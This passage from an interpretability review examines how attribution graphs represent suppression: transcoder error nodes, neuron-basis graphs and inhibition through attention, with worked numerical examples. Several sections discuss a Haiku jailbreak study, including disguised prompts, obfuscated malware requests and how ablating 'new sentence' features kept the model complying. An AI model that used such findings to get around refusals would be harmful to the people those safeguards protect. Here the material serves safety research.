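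Other studies had more mixed results. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a feature in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 that distinguishes known from unknown names fairly well. According to Che and Li's summary, steering with it didn't make the model better calibrated, and ablating several features increased hallucination. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder found sparse directions linked to made-up facts about unknown entities, and reported that steering with them changed the model's behaviour with little disruption.

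*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) steered four models along a direction for recognising questions that have no valid answer because of how they are constructed. The results were consistent with the rule that steering works when changing the answer takes less strength than disrupting the model. The paper notes that this explanation is post hoc and that several differences between the models could also account for the results.

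Nguyen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the idea that models decline by default. They studied ten instruction-tuned models on unanswerable questions and measured how much each attention head and MLP favoured answering over declining. Through most of the layers, the contributions favoured answering, even on questions the model went on to decline. Components that favoured declining acted mainly in the last layers, and often too weakly to change the outcome.

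This could be consistent with the Haiku circuit. Nguyen and colleagues measured direct effects on the output, so "can't answer" features in late layers would look like a late correction even if the dialogue format always activated them. Their questions also had missing information or no definite answer, and didn't depend on an unfamiliar name.

In one of their ablations, removing the components that favour answering switched 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. This is harder to explain by simple suppression, because removing components that mainly suppressed declining should make a model decline more often. The ablation also made the models much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, and random ablations of the same size had a smaller effect. These components seem to help a model distinguish the two kinds of question as well as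 push it to answer.

### Which links have causal support

| Link in the Haiku circuit | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Dialogue format activates "can't answer" | The graph, and the fact that Haiku guesses outside a dialogue |
| "Unknown name" activates "can't answer" | The graph; activating "unknown name" didn't make Haiku decline for Jordan |
| Features about Jordan activate "known answer" | The graph |
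| "Known answer" suppresses "can't answer" | The graph, and interventions on four prompts, generally at high strength |
| "Can't answer" leads to the apology | The graph, and interventions that mostly agreed with it |

Boosting the "known answer" features makes Haiku more likely to answer, and inhibiting them makes it less likely, which supports the direction of the inhibitory link. The interventions don't show that the features' natural activations are strong enough to explain why Haiku responds differently to Jordan and Batkin, or that the effect passes through the "can't answer" features.

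To test whether the circuit works at natural strength and along the route that the graph describes, researchers could copy the natural values of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt to the Batkin prompt. They would do this once with "can't answer" free to change and once with it held at its original activation. If Haiku named a sport only in the first run, the result would support both claims.

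## Error nodes and the computation the graph does not explain

Even an intervention at natural strength tests only the part of a mechanism that the transcoder has turned into features. The rest of each MLP's output goes into error nodes. The graph shows how strongly an error node raised or lowered a target, but not what the node represents or what caused it.

### What an error node can do to a negative edge

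An error node's edge to a target is the actual effect of the MLP's output on the target minus the combined effect of the features. Suppose the features writing to one layer's MLP output lower "can't answer" by 1.5 in total, but the real output lowers it by only 0.5. The error node's edge is then +1.0. Someone who looked only at the features would think this layer suppressed "can't answer" three times as strongly as it did.

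Different inputs to "can't answer" in the running example would lead to different explanations:

| | Default input | "Familiar name" | Error node | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +3.0 | −1.5 | +0.2 | 1.7 |
| Error supplies the inhibition | +3.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | 1.7 |
| Error offsets the inhibition | +3.0 | −1.5 | +1.7 | 3.2 |

When the error node contributes −1.0, it does most of the suppressing, and nobody can say which concept is responsible.

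When the error node contributes +1.7, the name's effect depends on where that +1.7 came from, which the graph doesn't show. If the +1.7 would be there without the name, removing the name would raise "can't answer" from 3.0 to 4.7, so the name does suppress it. But if the name itself produced the +1.7, through neurons that the transcoder imitates badly, removing the name would leave "can't answer" at 3.0, so the name has almost no net effect.

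Error nodes can also hide the source of an inhibitor's input. Suppose the "familiar name" feature has an activation of 3.0, with 0.6 from the tokens of the name and 2.4 from error nodes. The graph then supports the claim that this feature lowers "can't answer", but gives little evidence that recognising the name activated it.

### Errors that stay constant

When researchers perturb the local replacement model, every error term keeps its value from the original run. In the original model, the neurons behind that term would respond to the change. The local replacement model predicts that ablating "familiar name" in the original example will raise "can't answer" by 1.5, from 1.7 to 3.2. The real result depends on what the error term becomes:

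| Error term after the ablation | Real pre-activation | Real change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 3.2 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| +1.7 | 4.7 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| −1.0 | 2.0 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| −2.2 | 0.8 | −0.9 | +1.5 |

If the error term falls to −2.2, "can't answer" drops below its threshold of 1.0 and switches off. The name would then have been keeping it active, even though the edge between them is negative.

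Steering the original model doesn't reveal this if the constrained patch ends at the target's layer, because the patch also holds constant the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder didn't reconstruct.

Error nodes may also help explain why interventions have to be so strong. If the error nodes carry some of the same suppression as the features, ablating the features removes only part of it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions often capture a mechanism incompletely, even when the features play the roles the graph suggests.

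### How much of the computation is missing

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error, averaged over layers, of about 11.5% for the largest transcoder on their 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. If these are squared errors divided by the squared length of the output, which is the usual measure, the error vector is about a third as long as the output in the 18-layer model (√0.115 ≈ 0.34) and nearly half as long in Haiku (√0.217 ≈ 0.47). A vector of that length could easily outweigh the contribution of a single feature.

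Reconstruction error doesn't measure how much the missing part matters for a particular output, so the researchers also score whole graphs. Both scores use the influence calculation described earlier.

- The **replacement score** is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the words of the prompt. Only prompt tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so all influence ends at one or the other when a reader traces it back.
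- The **completeness score** measures how much of the input to each node comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, and gives more weight to nodes with more influence. It gives partial credit to a path that features explain for several steps before it reaches an error node.

Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score is higher because it also gives credit for the link between the feature and the logit.

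For a sentence about how to contact a patent examiner, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are about equally complete, but the per-layer one traces much less of the output back to the prompt, probably because its paths are longer. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. If error nodes take 20% of the influence at every step, 64% is left after two steps and 41% after four. Larger transcoders also improved the scores, but with diminishing returns.

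Pruning lowers the scores further, because the influence of every removed node now counts as error. In one graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym, the effect was:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers can restore a pruned node and trace its inputs, which they can't do with an error node. But most published claims about suppression come from simplified diagrams with even fewer nodes. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise an addition problem as maths.

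A high score only weakly supports any particular negative edge. The scores ignore signs, so an error node that contributes −1.0 counts the same as one that contributes +1.0. They also describe the whole graph, so the feature that matters for a claim could still get most of its input from error nodes.

It would be more useful to report the signed total of the error edges onto the suppressed feature next to the edge from the inhibitor. In the original example, an error total of +0.2 against an inhibitor edge of −1.5 would be reassuring about this prompt, but it wouldn't show how the error would change after an ablation.

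### A refusal with no visible cause

Averages also hide prompts on which the transcoder fails almost completely. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for malware that was disguised with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. In the graph, features related to refusal are active where the reply begins, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

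They don't find this surprising, because such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data. But it is a serious limitation for safety research, since people trying to get around a model's refusals often use unusual text. If the disguise had worked, the graph would probably have been even less informative. The refusal features might have been inactive and so missing from the graph, and anything that suppressed them could have been inside the error nodes. A researcher couldn't tell whether the model had recognised the danger but something had suppressed the refusal, or the model had never understood the request.

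### What the errors contain

Some of the missing computation probably involves ordinary concepts. Ameisen and colleagues say that their transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. A larger transcoder could represent part of an error node as features, and one of these might be an inhibitor.

The rest may not correspond to any concept. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of a sparse autoencoder's input could predict about half of its error. They suggested that the predictable half contains features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, while much of the other half comes from the autoencoder itself. If this also holds for transcoders, some error edges correct the transcoder's own mistakes, as in the case where the features exaggerated a layer's suppression, and it would be a mistake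 to label those edges with a concept.

Error nodes also affect the model's behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues built graphs from autoencoder features and found that removing the residual stream's error nodes did much more damage than removing those of the MLP and attention layers. Some of this damage may occur because the removal gives later layers activations unlike any they normally receive, so it doesn't prove that the error nodes contain meaningful steps.

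### Graphs built from the model's own neurons

Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids reconstruction error. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions, plus a constant in some models, so no error node is needed. Ameisen and colleagues noted in 2025 that neurons could replace transcoder features with the rest of the method unchanged.

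A direct negative edge would also be better evidence about the original model in such a graph, because neurons are part of that model. With attention and normalisation fixed, a direct edge between two neurons depends only on the original model's weights and its activations on that prompt, so a negative one couldn't be an artifact of a badly trained transcoder. It could still be unimportant, or other paths could cancel its effect.

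Several works from 2026 dispute the usual objection that neurons are too hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single job.

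Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If suppression is also spread across many neurons, each negative edge between two neurons may be very small, and researchers would have to add up many of them to see the effect.

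Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worries that a neuron with an innocent description could have a very different role in combination with another neuron. The same worry applies to inhibition, since a description of what activates a neuron doesn't show what it suppresses.

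### How many neurons a graph needs

A transcoder sets most features to exactly zero, but most neurons are always at least slightly active. A readable graph of neurons has to leave out the weakly active ones, so it too leaves some of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues tested this approach by setting neurons below a threshold to zero. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the thresholded neurons on all their measures.

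Later results are more favourable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. The earlier result compared neurons with transcoders, not sparse autoencoders, so the two findings are compatible.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, but 320 neurons per token remained in each layer, not counting those in the one expert that is always on. By comparison, the largest Haiku transcoder has an average of 235 active features per token.

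In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed per token, allowing each model the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model had about twenty times as many neurons, so it still needed more of them per token. Neuron graphs will therefore probably get harder to read as models grow.

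The neurons that a graph leaves out are still easier to deal with than an error node, because a researcher can look up any of them, trace its inputs and put it back in the graph.

### What a negative sign means between neurons

Unlike transcoder features, neurons in many current models can have negative activations, because these models use a gated design. Each neuron multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

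Both g and u are weighted sums of the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large, so it acts as a gate. Because u can have either sign, so can the activation. An input can therefore weaken a neuron by closing its gate, while the effect of an input that lowers u depends on the neuron's current sign. Suppose the gate is at 2.0 and u is either +3.0 or −3.0:

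| Change | Activation starting at +6.0 | Activation starting at −6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| u falls by 1.0 | +4.0 | −8.0 |
| Gate falls to 1.0 | +3.0 | −3.0 |

Lowering u weakens the positive neuron but strengthens the negative one. This matters for a real neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its negative activations support the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An input that pushed u further below zero would have a negative edge onto this neuron but would increase the support for "John".

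Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at both extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, so a graph can't discard the low end as weak. A neuron graph would need to treat each extreme as a separate node, and to count an edge as inhibitory only if it moves the activation towards zero. If a neuron's gate closed completely, a graph limited to strong neurons would still omit the suppressed neuron.

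### Whether anyone has checked the negative edges

The tests of neurons above measured what neurons respond to, what they add to the output and how many of them a model needs. They didn't compare the sign of a negative edge with the result of an intervention, and neither did the safety tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). In those safety tests, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did and steered models about as well as trained methods. Those neurons could be good starting points for tracing a refusal, but their ability to detect harmful text doesn't show what suppresses the response to it.

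Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, compared transcoder features with neurons on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used a language model to sort the nodes of each graph into feature groups. In graphs built with per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, this method found a group for the intermediate step (Texas, in the example) in 97 cases. They then ran it on graphs of Gemma-2-2B's own neurons.

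Setting a transcoder group to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely. These interventions were weaker than those in the Haiku experiments, so the result is good evidence that the groups matter. But they tested support rather than inhibition, since a group for Texas supports "Austin".

The grouping method could hide inhibition because it sorts nodes by their descriptions and ignores the edges between them. A feature for familiar names and one for unfamiliar names could end up in the same "names" group, although they have opposite effects on "can't answer". Researchers looking for suppression would have to check the signs within each group first.

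A signed test on neurons would leave fewer possible explanations for a wrong prediction, because it would not use a transcoder. If ablating an inhibitory neuron failed to strengthen its target, the cause might be the gates of other neurons, a change in normalisation, or attention, which neuron graphs also usually hold fixed.

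## Suppression that works through attention

One feature can suppress another by changing where the model attends. Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they have no edges for this kind of suppression, whether their nodes are transcoder features or neurons. In an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, effects missing from the graph determined whether the model refused a dangerous request.

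### What a head copies and where it attends

An attention head has two halves with separate weights. The query-key (QK) half determines where the head attends. It turns the vector at the current position into a query and the vector at each position so far into a key, and gives each of those positions a score:

score = (query · key) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in the query. The softmax function converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. The output-value (OV) half determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

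An attribution graph records what the OV half of an attention head copies and treats the shares of attention as fixed. In a hypothetical example, a head can attend to token A or token B. A feature at token A would add 4.0 to a target if the head attended only to A, and token B holds nothing relevant. Another feature, the "diverter", is active at the position the head attends from.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Attention to A | Input to the target |
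|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverter off | 2 | 0 | 88% | +3.5 |
| Diverter lowers A's score by 3 | −1 | 0 | 27% | +1.1 |
| Diverter raises B's score by 3 | 2 | 3 | 27% | +1.1 |

The diverter reduces the target's input by about 2.4. In the graphs of the last two cases, the feature on A has an edge of +1.1 to the target and the diverter has no edge to it. In the last row, the diverter only increases the attention to B, and A's share falls because the shares must add up to 100%.

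A word with only a small edge in the graph may therefore still play an important role. When the 18-layer model studied by Ameisen and colleagues completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has minimal influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it contributes mainly by shaping attention. They also found many prompts on which the graph was essentially useless because it left out the attention computation.

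### Choosing between two names

The best-known case of suppression by redirected attention is older than attribution graphs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

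They traced this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others, called S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), read this signal at the second "John" and write it into the residual stream at the end of the sentence. There it changes the queries of the Name Mover heads so that they attend less to both mentions of "John". Name Movers copy whichever name they attend to, so they output "Mary".

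To find the S-Inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's signal to the Name Movers' queries with the signal that head produces on a sentence with three unrelated names. They left the head's other paths unchanged and let later layers respond. For four heads, this substantially reduced the model's preference for "Mary".

An attribution graph of the sentence would show "Mary" supporting the right answer and "John" contributing little to the wrong one. It would have no edge for the change in the queries that makes "John" contribute so little.

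The same model also has suppression that a graph can record. Two Negative Name Mover heads attend to a name and write in the opposite direction, which lowers that name's logit. This happens in the OV half, so it would appear as a negative edge from the name to its own logit. These heads mostly lower the logit of the right answer, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model hedge. A reader looking for suppression in the graph would find these heads, which lower the logit of "Mary", but miss the ones that rule out "John".

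Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, recovered much of this circuit with a method called Unpack, which needs neither interventions nor a trained substitute. Unpack starts from a logit and works backward to the words of the prompt, dividing positive and negative credit for the logit among the model's components. At each attention head, it traces credit separately through the query, the key and the value (what the head copies).

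Chen and colleagues traced back from the Name Movers on 100 sentences in GPT-2 small. The highest-ranked S-Inhibition head had a median rank of 1 among the components feeding their queries, where one appeared every time, and 10 among those feeding their keys, where one appeared 48% of the time. This matches the 2022 account, in which the suppression passes through the queries.

These rankings exclude the model's first-layer heads. With those included, the median rank on the query route falls to 3. The first-layer heads rank just as high when no name repeats, so Chen and colleagues think they act as a constant background. By contrast, the share of credit going to one S-Inhibition head fell by 59% when no name repeated.

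They then looked for the same suppression in five Pythia models, a family of open models trained in the same way at different sizes. They measured how much credit each mention of the repeated name gets for predicting that name over the right answer. As a control, they used sentences with three different names, and measured how much credit the third name gets for predicting the second. The figures are percentages of all positive credit:

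| Parameters | First mention | Second mention | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | +26.2 | +1.5 | +14.1 |
| 410 million | +48.8 | −18.1 | +1.9 |
| 1.4 billion | +41.3 | −39.6 | +4.4 |
| 2.8 billion | +35.1 | +3.4 | +5.1 |
| 6.9 billion | +33.9 | −29.3 | +4.1 |

In every model, the second mention gets much less credit than the first, and less than an unrelated name gets in the same position. In three models, its credit is negative, so the second "John" counts against predicting "John". The pattern is weakest in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

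This is good evidence that the second mention suppresses the name across a fortyfold range of model sizes. It is weaker evidence about how, because each figure adds up the credit from all three routes, so some of the suppression in the larger models could pass through values instead of queries. Chen and colleagues also stress that Unpack measures what a component contributed in the actual run, which may differ from the effect of removing it. Their scores for individual components did correlate with the damage from ablating them, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 within layers for effects through attention. But those scores are unsigned, so the comparison doesn't test suppression.

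### The "new sentence" experiment

Lindsey and colleagues encountered the same gap while studying a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The prompt disguised the dangerous topic so that Haiku had to work it out while writing its answer. Haiku complied for about a sentence, then started a new one with "However" and refused. The researchers wanted to know why it refused at that point and not earlier.

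Two groups of features support "However" in its graph. One responds to harmful requests, and the model's own words have activated it by this point. The other group, which the researchers call "new sentence" features, is active at sentence boundaries. The researchers suggested that Haiku was already primed to refuse but did not do so until a new sentence began.

To test this, they set the "new sentence" features to zero, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to respond:

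| "New sentence" features | Attention | What Haiku does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Refuses, starting with "However" |
| Set to zero | Frozen | Mostly stops saying "However" and refuses directly |
| Set to zero | Free | Continues to comply |

In the frozen run, removing the "new sentence" features makes "However" less likely and another opening replaces it, as the graph predicts. Only the wording of the refusal changes. But when attention patterns can change, removing the same features stops the refusal itself. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that their graphs are missing the key mechanism, which seems to depend on how the model computes its attention patterns.

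A made-up example shows how one model can produce both results. Suppose the "new sentence" features add 8 to the logit for "However". A group of refusal features adds its activation to the logit for "I" and subtracts 0.4 times its activation from the logit for "However". The logit for continuing to comply stays at 3. The refusal features get their input from earlier words through attention, and the "new sentence" features direct attention to those words.

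| "New sentence" features | Activation of refusal features | "I" | "However" | Comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | Refuses with "However" |
| Off, attention frozen | 5 | 5 | −2 | 3 | Refuses with "I" |
| Off, attention free | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 3 | Complies |

A graph of the first row would correctly contain the +8 edge and the −2 edge onto "However". It would have no edge for the effect that raises the refusal features from 1 to 5, because that effect passes through the attention pattern. The frozen test can't reveal this omission because it holds the same pattern fixed, so a prediction confirmed under frozen attention is weak evidence about what the model will do in ordinary use.

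The experiment has some advantages over most of the interventions on familiar names. The researchers removed the features instead of amplifying them far beyond their normal level, and they judged the result by what Haiku wrote. The result also fits Haiku's behaviour without any intervention, since the jailbreak became somewhat more effective when the reply contained no sentence breaks.

But the experiment doesn't show which heads responded, or where they attended instead. The "new sentence" features might direct attention towards the dangerous content, as in the example with invented numbers, which would activate the refusal. Or they might draw attention away from the half-finished answer, which would suppress compliance and is the only one of the two that would count as suppression by diverted attention.

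Researchers could tell them apart by repeating the free run and restoring the normal attention patterns of a few heads at a time. If restoring certain heads brought back the refusal, those heads would carry the effect, and their patterns would show what they had stopped attending to. Ablating other features of similar strength would show whether the refusal is simply fragile at that point. These results concern only one jailbreak on one small model.

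### A refusal that nothing had suppressed

Lindsey and colleagues also asked why Haiku didn't refuse earlier, as soon as it had written the name of the dangerous item. They found two features at that point that might have led to a refusal, but these were only about 30% and 10% as active as when a user asked the question openly. The graph couldn't show why, because it leaves out inactive features.

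Something may have been suppressing the refusal. The researchers proposed instead that the attention heads had failed to combine the dangerous topic with the request for instructions. Haiku had features for each, but hardly any for the two combined.

They tested this by activating a feature that represents making the dangerous item, just after Haiku had named it. The "harmful request" features then became active, and Haiku could refuse at once. Activating features for the general topic instead raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, at any strength they tried.

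These results suggest that the refusal lacked input and wasn't suppressed. They don't rule out suppression, because the researchers steered the feature at ten times its later activation, and an input that strong could overcome an inhibitor. The same steering didn't produce the refusal when attention was frozen, so a researcher who ran only the frozen version might have rejected a correct explanation.

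### The negative edge onto "However"

In the graph for "However", the word that opened Haiku's refusal, one group of refusal-related features has a negative edge that lowers the word's logit. A reader could easily mistake this edge for evidence that something in the model was suppressing the refusal and that the jailbreak had exploited it.

But the same features raise the logit for "I", which is how Haiku begins a direct refusal. Lindsey and colleagues describe two competing ways of refusing. The inhibitory edge connects these two ways, so it doesn't show how the model chooses between refusing and complying. In the first row of the invented numbers, ablating the refusal features would raise the logit for "However" from 6 to 8 and lower the logit for "I" from 5 to 0, but the model would still refuse.

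The experiment didn't test this edge directly, because the researchers ablated the "new sentence" features rather than the refusal features that suppress "However". The direct refusal in the frozen run is consistent with a real edge, but it would also occur if "However" had only lost its support.

The confusion comes partly from tracing a single word's logit. Haiku can refuse with "However" or with "I", so a graph of either logit mixes the decision to refuse with the choice of wording. Researchers could instead trace the difference in logits between words that open a refusal and words that continue the answer. The effect of an edge that moves support from one refusal word to another would then largely cancel out. That graph still wouldn't show why the model attends where it does.

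### Attributing attention to pairs of features

A few months after the Haiku study, Kamath and colleagues published a way to explain attention scores themselves. It relies on the fact that both the query and the key are linear functions of the residual stream. If researchers write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs, with one feature from the query's position and one from the key's. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula in full:

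score = (1/√d) × [Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) + bias terms]

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query's position, and qᵢ is that feature's vector after the head has turned it into a query. Similarly, zⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key's position, and kⱼ is that feature's vector after the head has turned it into a key. The bias terms cover constants from the head or the features. Kamath and colleagues also include the part of the residual stream that their features do not reconstruct.

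The sign of a pair comes entirely from its weight, qᵢ · kⱼ, as with an edge between features. A negative pair makes the head attend less to the key feature's position. It is the closest thing in attention to an inhibitory edge, but it needs two active features instead of one, and its effect depends on what the head would have copied. Attending less suppresses a word if the head would have copied support for it, but promotes the word if the head would have copied suppression.

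Researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then splits into a contribution from each head, plus the parts that bypass attention. However, effects through MLP layers are linear with transcoders but not with this method, so an edge may describe only what happens very close to the original run.

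The clearest inhibitory pairs come from a question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", and answers "No" if the prompt says red. Two sets of heads link the stated colour to the word "banana". The researchers call them concordance heads, which respond when the two fit, and discordance heads, which respond when they don't:

| Pair of features | Effect on concordance heads' attention | Effect on discordance heads' attention |
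|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red and banana | Lowers it | Raises it |

With "yellow" in the prompt, the researchers turned down a yellow feature and turned up a red one in only these heads' queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No" at moderate steering strengths. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering.

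This confirms that the pairs control the answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the negative ones. The intervention removed a positive pair and added a negative one in the concordance heads, and did the reverse in the discordance heads. To test inhibition alone, researchers could add the red feature to the concordance heads' queries and change nothing else.

There is also some evidence that these negative pairs recur on other prompts. When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether 18 + 5 is 23, and then whether 18 + 6 is 23, the same heads seemed to separate the true sum from the false one, with the signs reversing in the same way. The discordance heads' query-key weights also tend to be negative overall when measured without features, so the autoencoders probably did not create the inhibition.

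The method's other examples mainly concern why a head attends to a position. In one, Haiku repeats the name "Sally" after the second "Aunt" in a passage, partly because features for the names of aunts and uncles match on the query and key sides. Kamath and colleagues stopped the repetition by removing that feature from the keys, but they had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later head compensates. Wang and colleagues saw similar compensation in GPT-2, where backup heads copied the name once the usual ones were ablated. Kamath and colleagues needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. Freezing attention can therefore exaggerate an effect as well as hide one.

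The main limit for suppression is that positions compete for attention. The formula explains one position's score, but that position's share of attention depends on the scores of all positions. In the last row of the first table, the diverter raises B's score and leaves A's unchanged, so it would not appear in a list of the pairs for A. It would appear in the pairs for B, but a researcher has to know to look there. Kamath and colleagues say they have no automatic way to find important inhibitory effects and still do so by hand.

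Searching by hand is slow because there are so many feature pairs. With 235 active features at each position, the average for Haiku's largest transcoder, one head would have about 55,000 pairs for every two positions. Ameisen and colleagues also warned that a behaviour may be spread across several heads, so looking at the pairs in only one head could be misleading.

The features may also leave part of a score unexplained. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) shows how to measure this. The method splits a query into the parts that lie along known groups of features and a remainder, then calculates how much each part adds to the score. If two groups overlap, the split depends on which is removed first, because the overlap is counted as part of that group. But a large remainder would still mean that researchers can't yet say why a head attended where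 it did.

Kamath and colleagues' examples don't include a refusal. Applying their method to the jailbreak could show which pairs involving "new sentence" features moved attention, and whether those pairs raised the score of the dangerous content or lowered the score of the unfinished answer.

### Replacing the attention layers

Other researchers replace attention layers with sparse, more interpretable parts, much as transcoders replace MLPs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced Lorsa in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa breaks an attention layer into many small units, each meant to do one thing. In the 2025 version of the paper, they combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace every layer of a two-layer model. They used pairs of features to explain where the Lorsa units attend, and recovered the circuit for repeating an earlier sequence.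 That circuit promotes a word instead of suppressing one, and they say the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

The approach now works on a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, can draw such graphs for it. The graphs combine transcoder features with Lorsa nodes. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that a reader can see which single features and which pairs contributed most to where each Lorsa node attends. The announcement's example is the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which again concerns support for an answer.

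These graphs give attention its own nodes, but they could still miss suppression because Lorsa units, like transcoder features, are sparse. If a diverter moved attention so completely that a unit became inactive, a graph of active units would omit both the unit and the list of pairs that would have explained why it was inactive.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes a different approach and breaks up the model's own weights. The nodes in its graphs are parts of the weight matrices, including those that produce keys. An edge can therefore run from a key at an earlier position to an attention head's output at a later one, so a change in where the head attends can have its own edge. But the method doesn't count a source that researchers could ablate without changing the output. If two parts suppress the same thing and either one is enough, both could be missing from the graph.

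Choosing between two names would be a good first test for all of these methods because the answer is already known from interventions. A method that captures suppression through attention should find a negative pair between the query-side signal that "John" is a repeat and the key-side mentions of "John". Kamath and colleagues note that earlier work computed feature pairs for the important heads in this task, starting from the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. Finding those heads and the negative pair without using prior knowledge of where they are would be a harder test.

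## Refusal circuits compared across prompts

Even a correct graph of one refusal doesn't show whether the same suppression occurs on other prompts. Researchers have compared refusals across as many as 200 prompts, but most of the shared effects they found are excitatory. The comparison is also difficult because a model can use the same mechanism on two prompts whose graphs share almost no features.

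### Why shared features undercount shared mechanisms

Large transcoders often learn many narrow features for what a person would call a single concept, a problem known as feature splitting. Researchers at Anthropic wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had more specialised features.

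Suppose that "familiar name" in the running example is really two features, one for athletes and one for scientists:

| Question about | Active inhibitor | Activation | Weight onto "can't answer" | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An athlete | "Familiar athlete" | 3.0 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| A scientist | "Familiar scientist" | 3.0 | −0.48 | −1.44 |

The two graphs share no inhibitor, yet familiarity suppresses "can't answer" almost equally in both. The number of shared features is only a lower bound on how much of the mechanism the two prompts share. Feature splitting can also hide an inhibitor within a single graph. If five narrow features contributed −0.3 each, a reader might dismiss each as too weak to matter, although together they would contribute −1.5.

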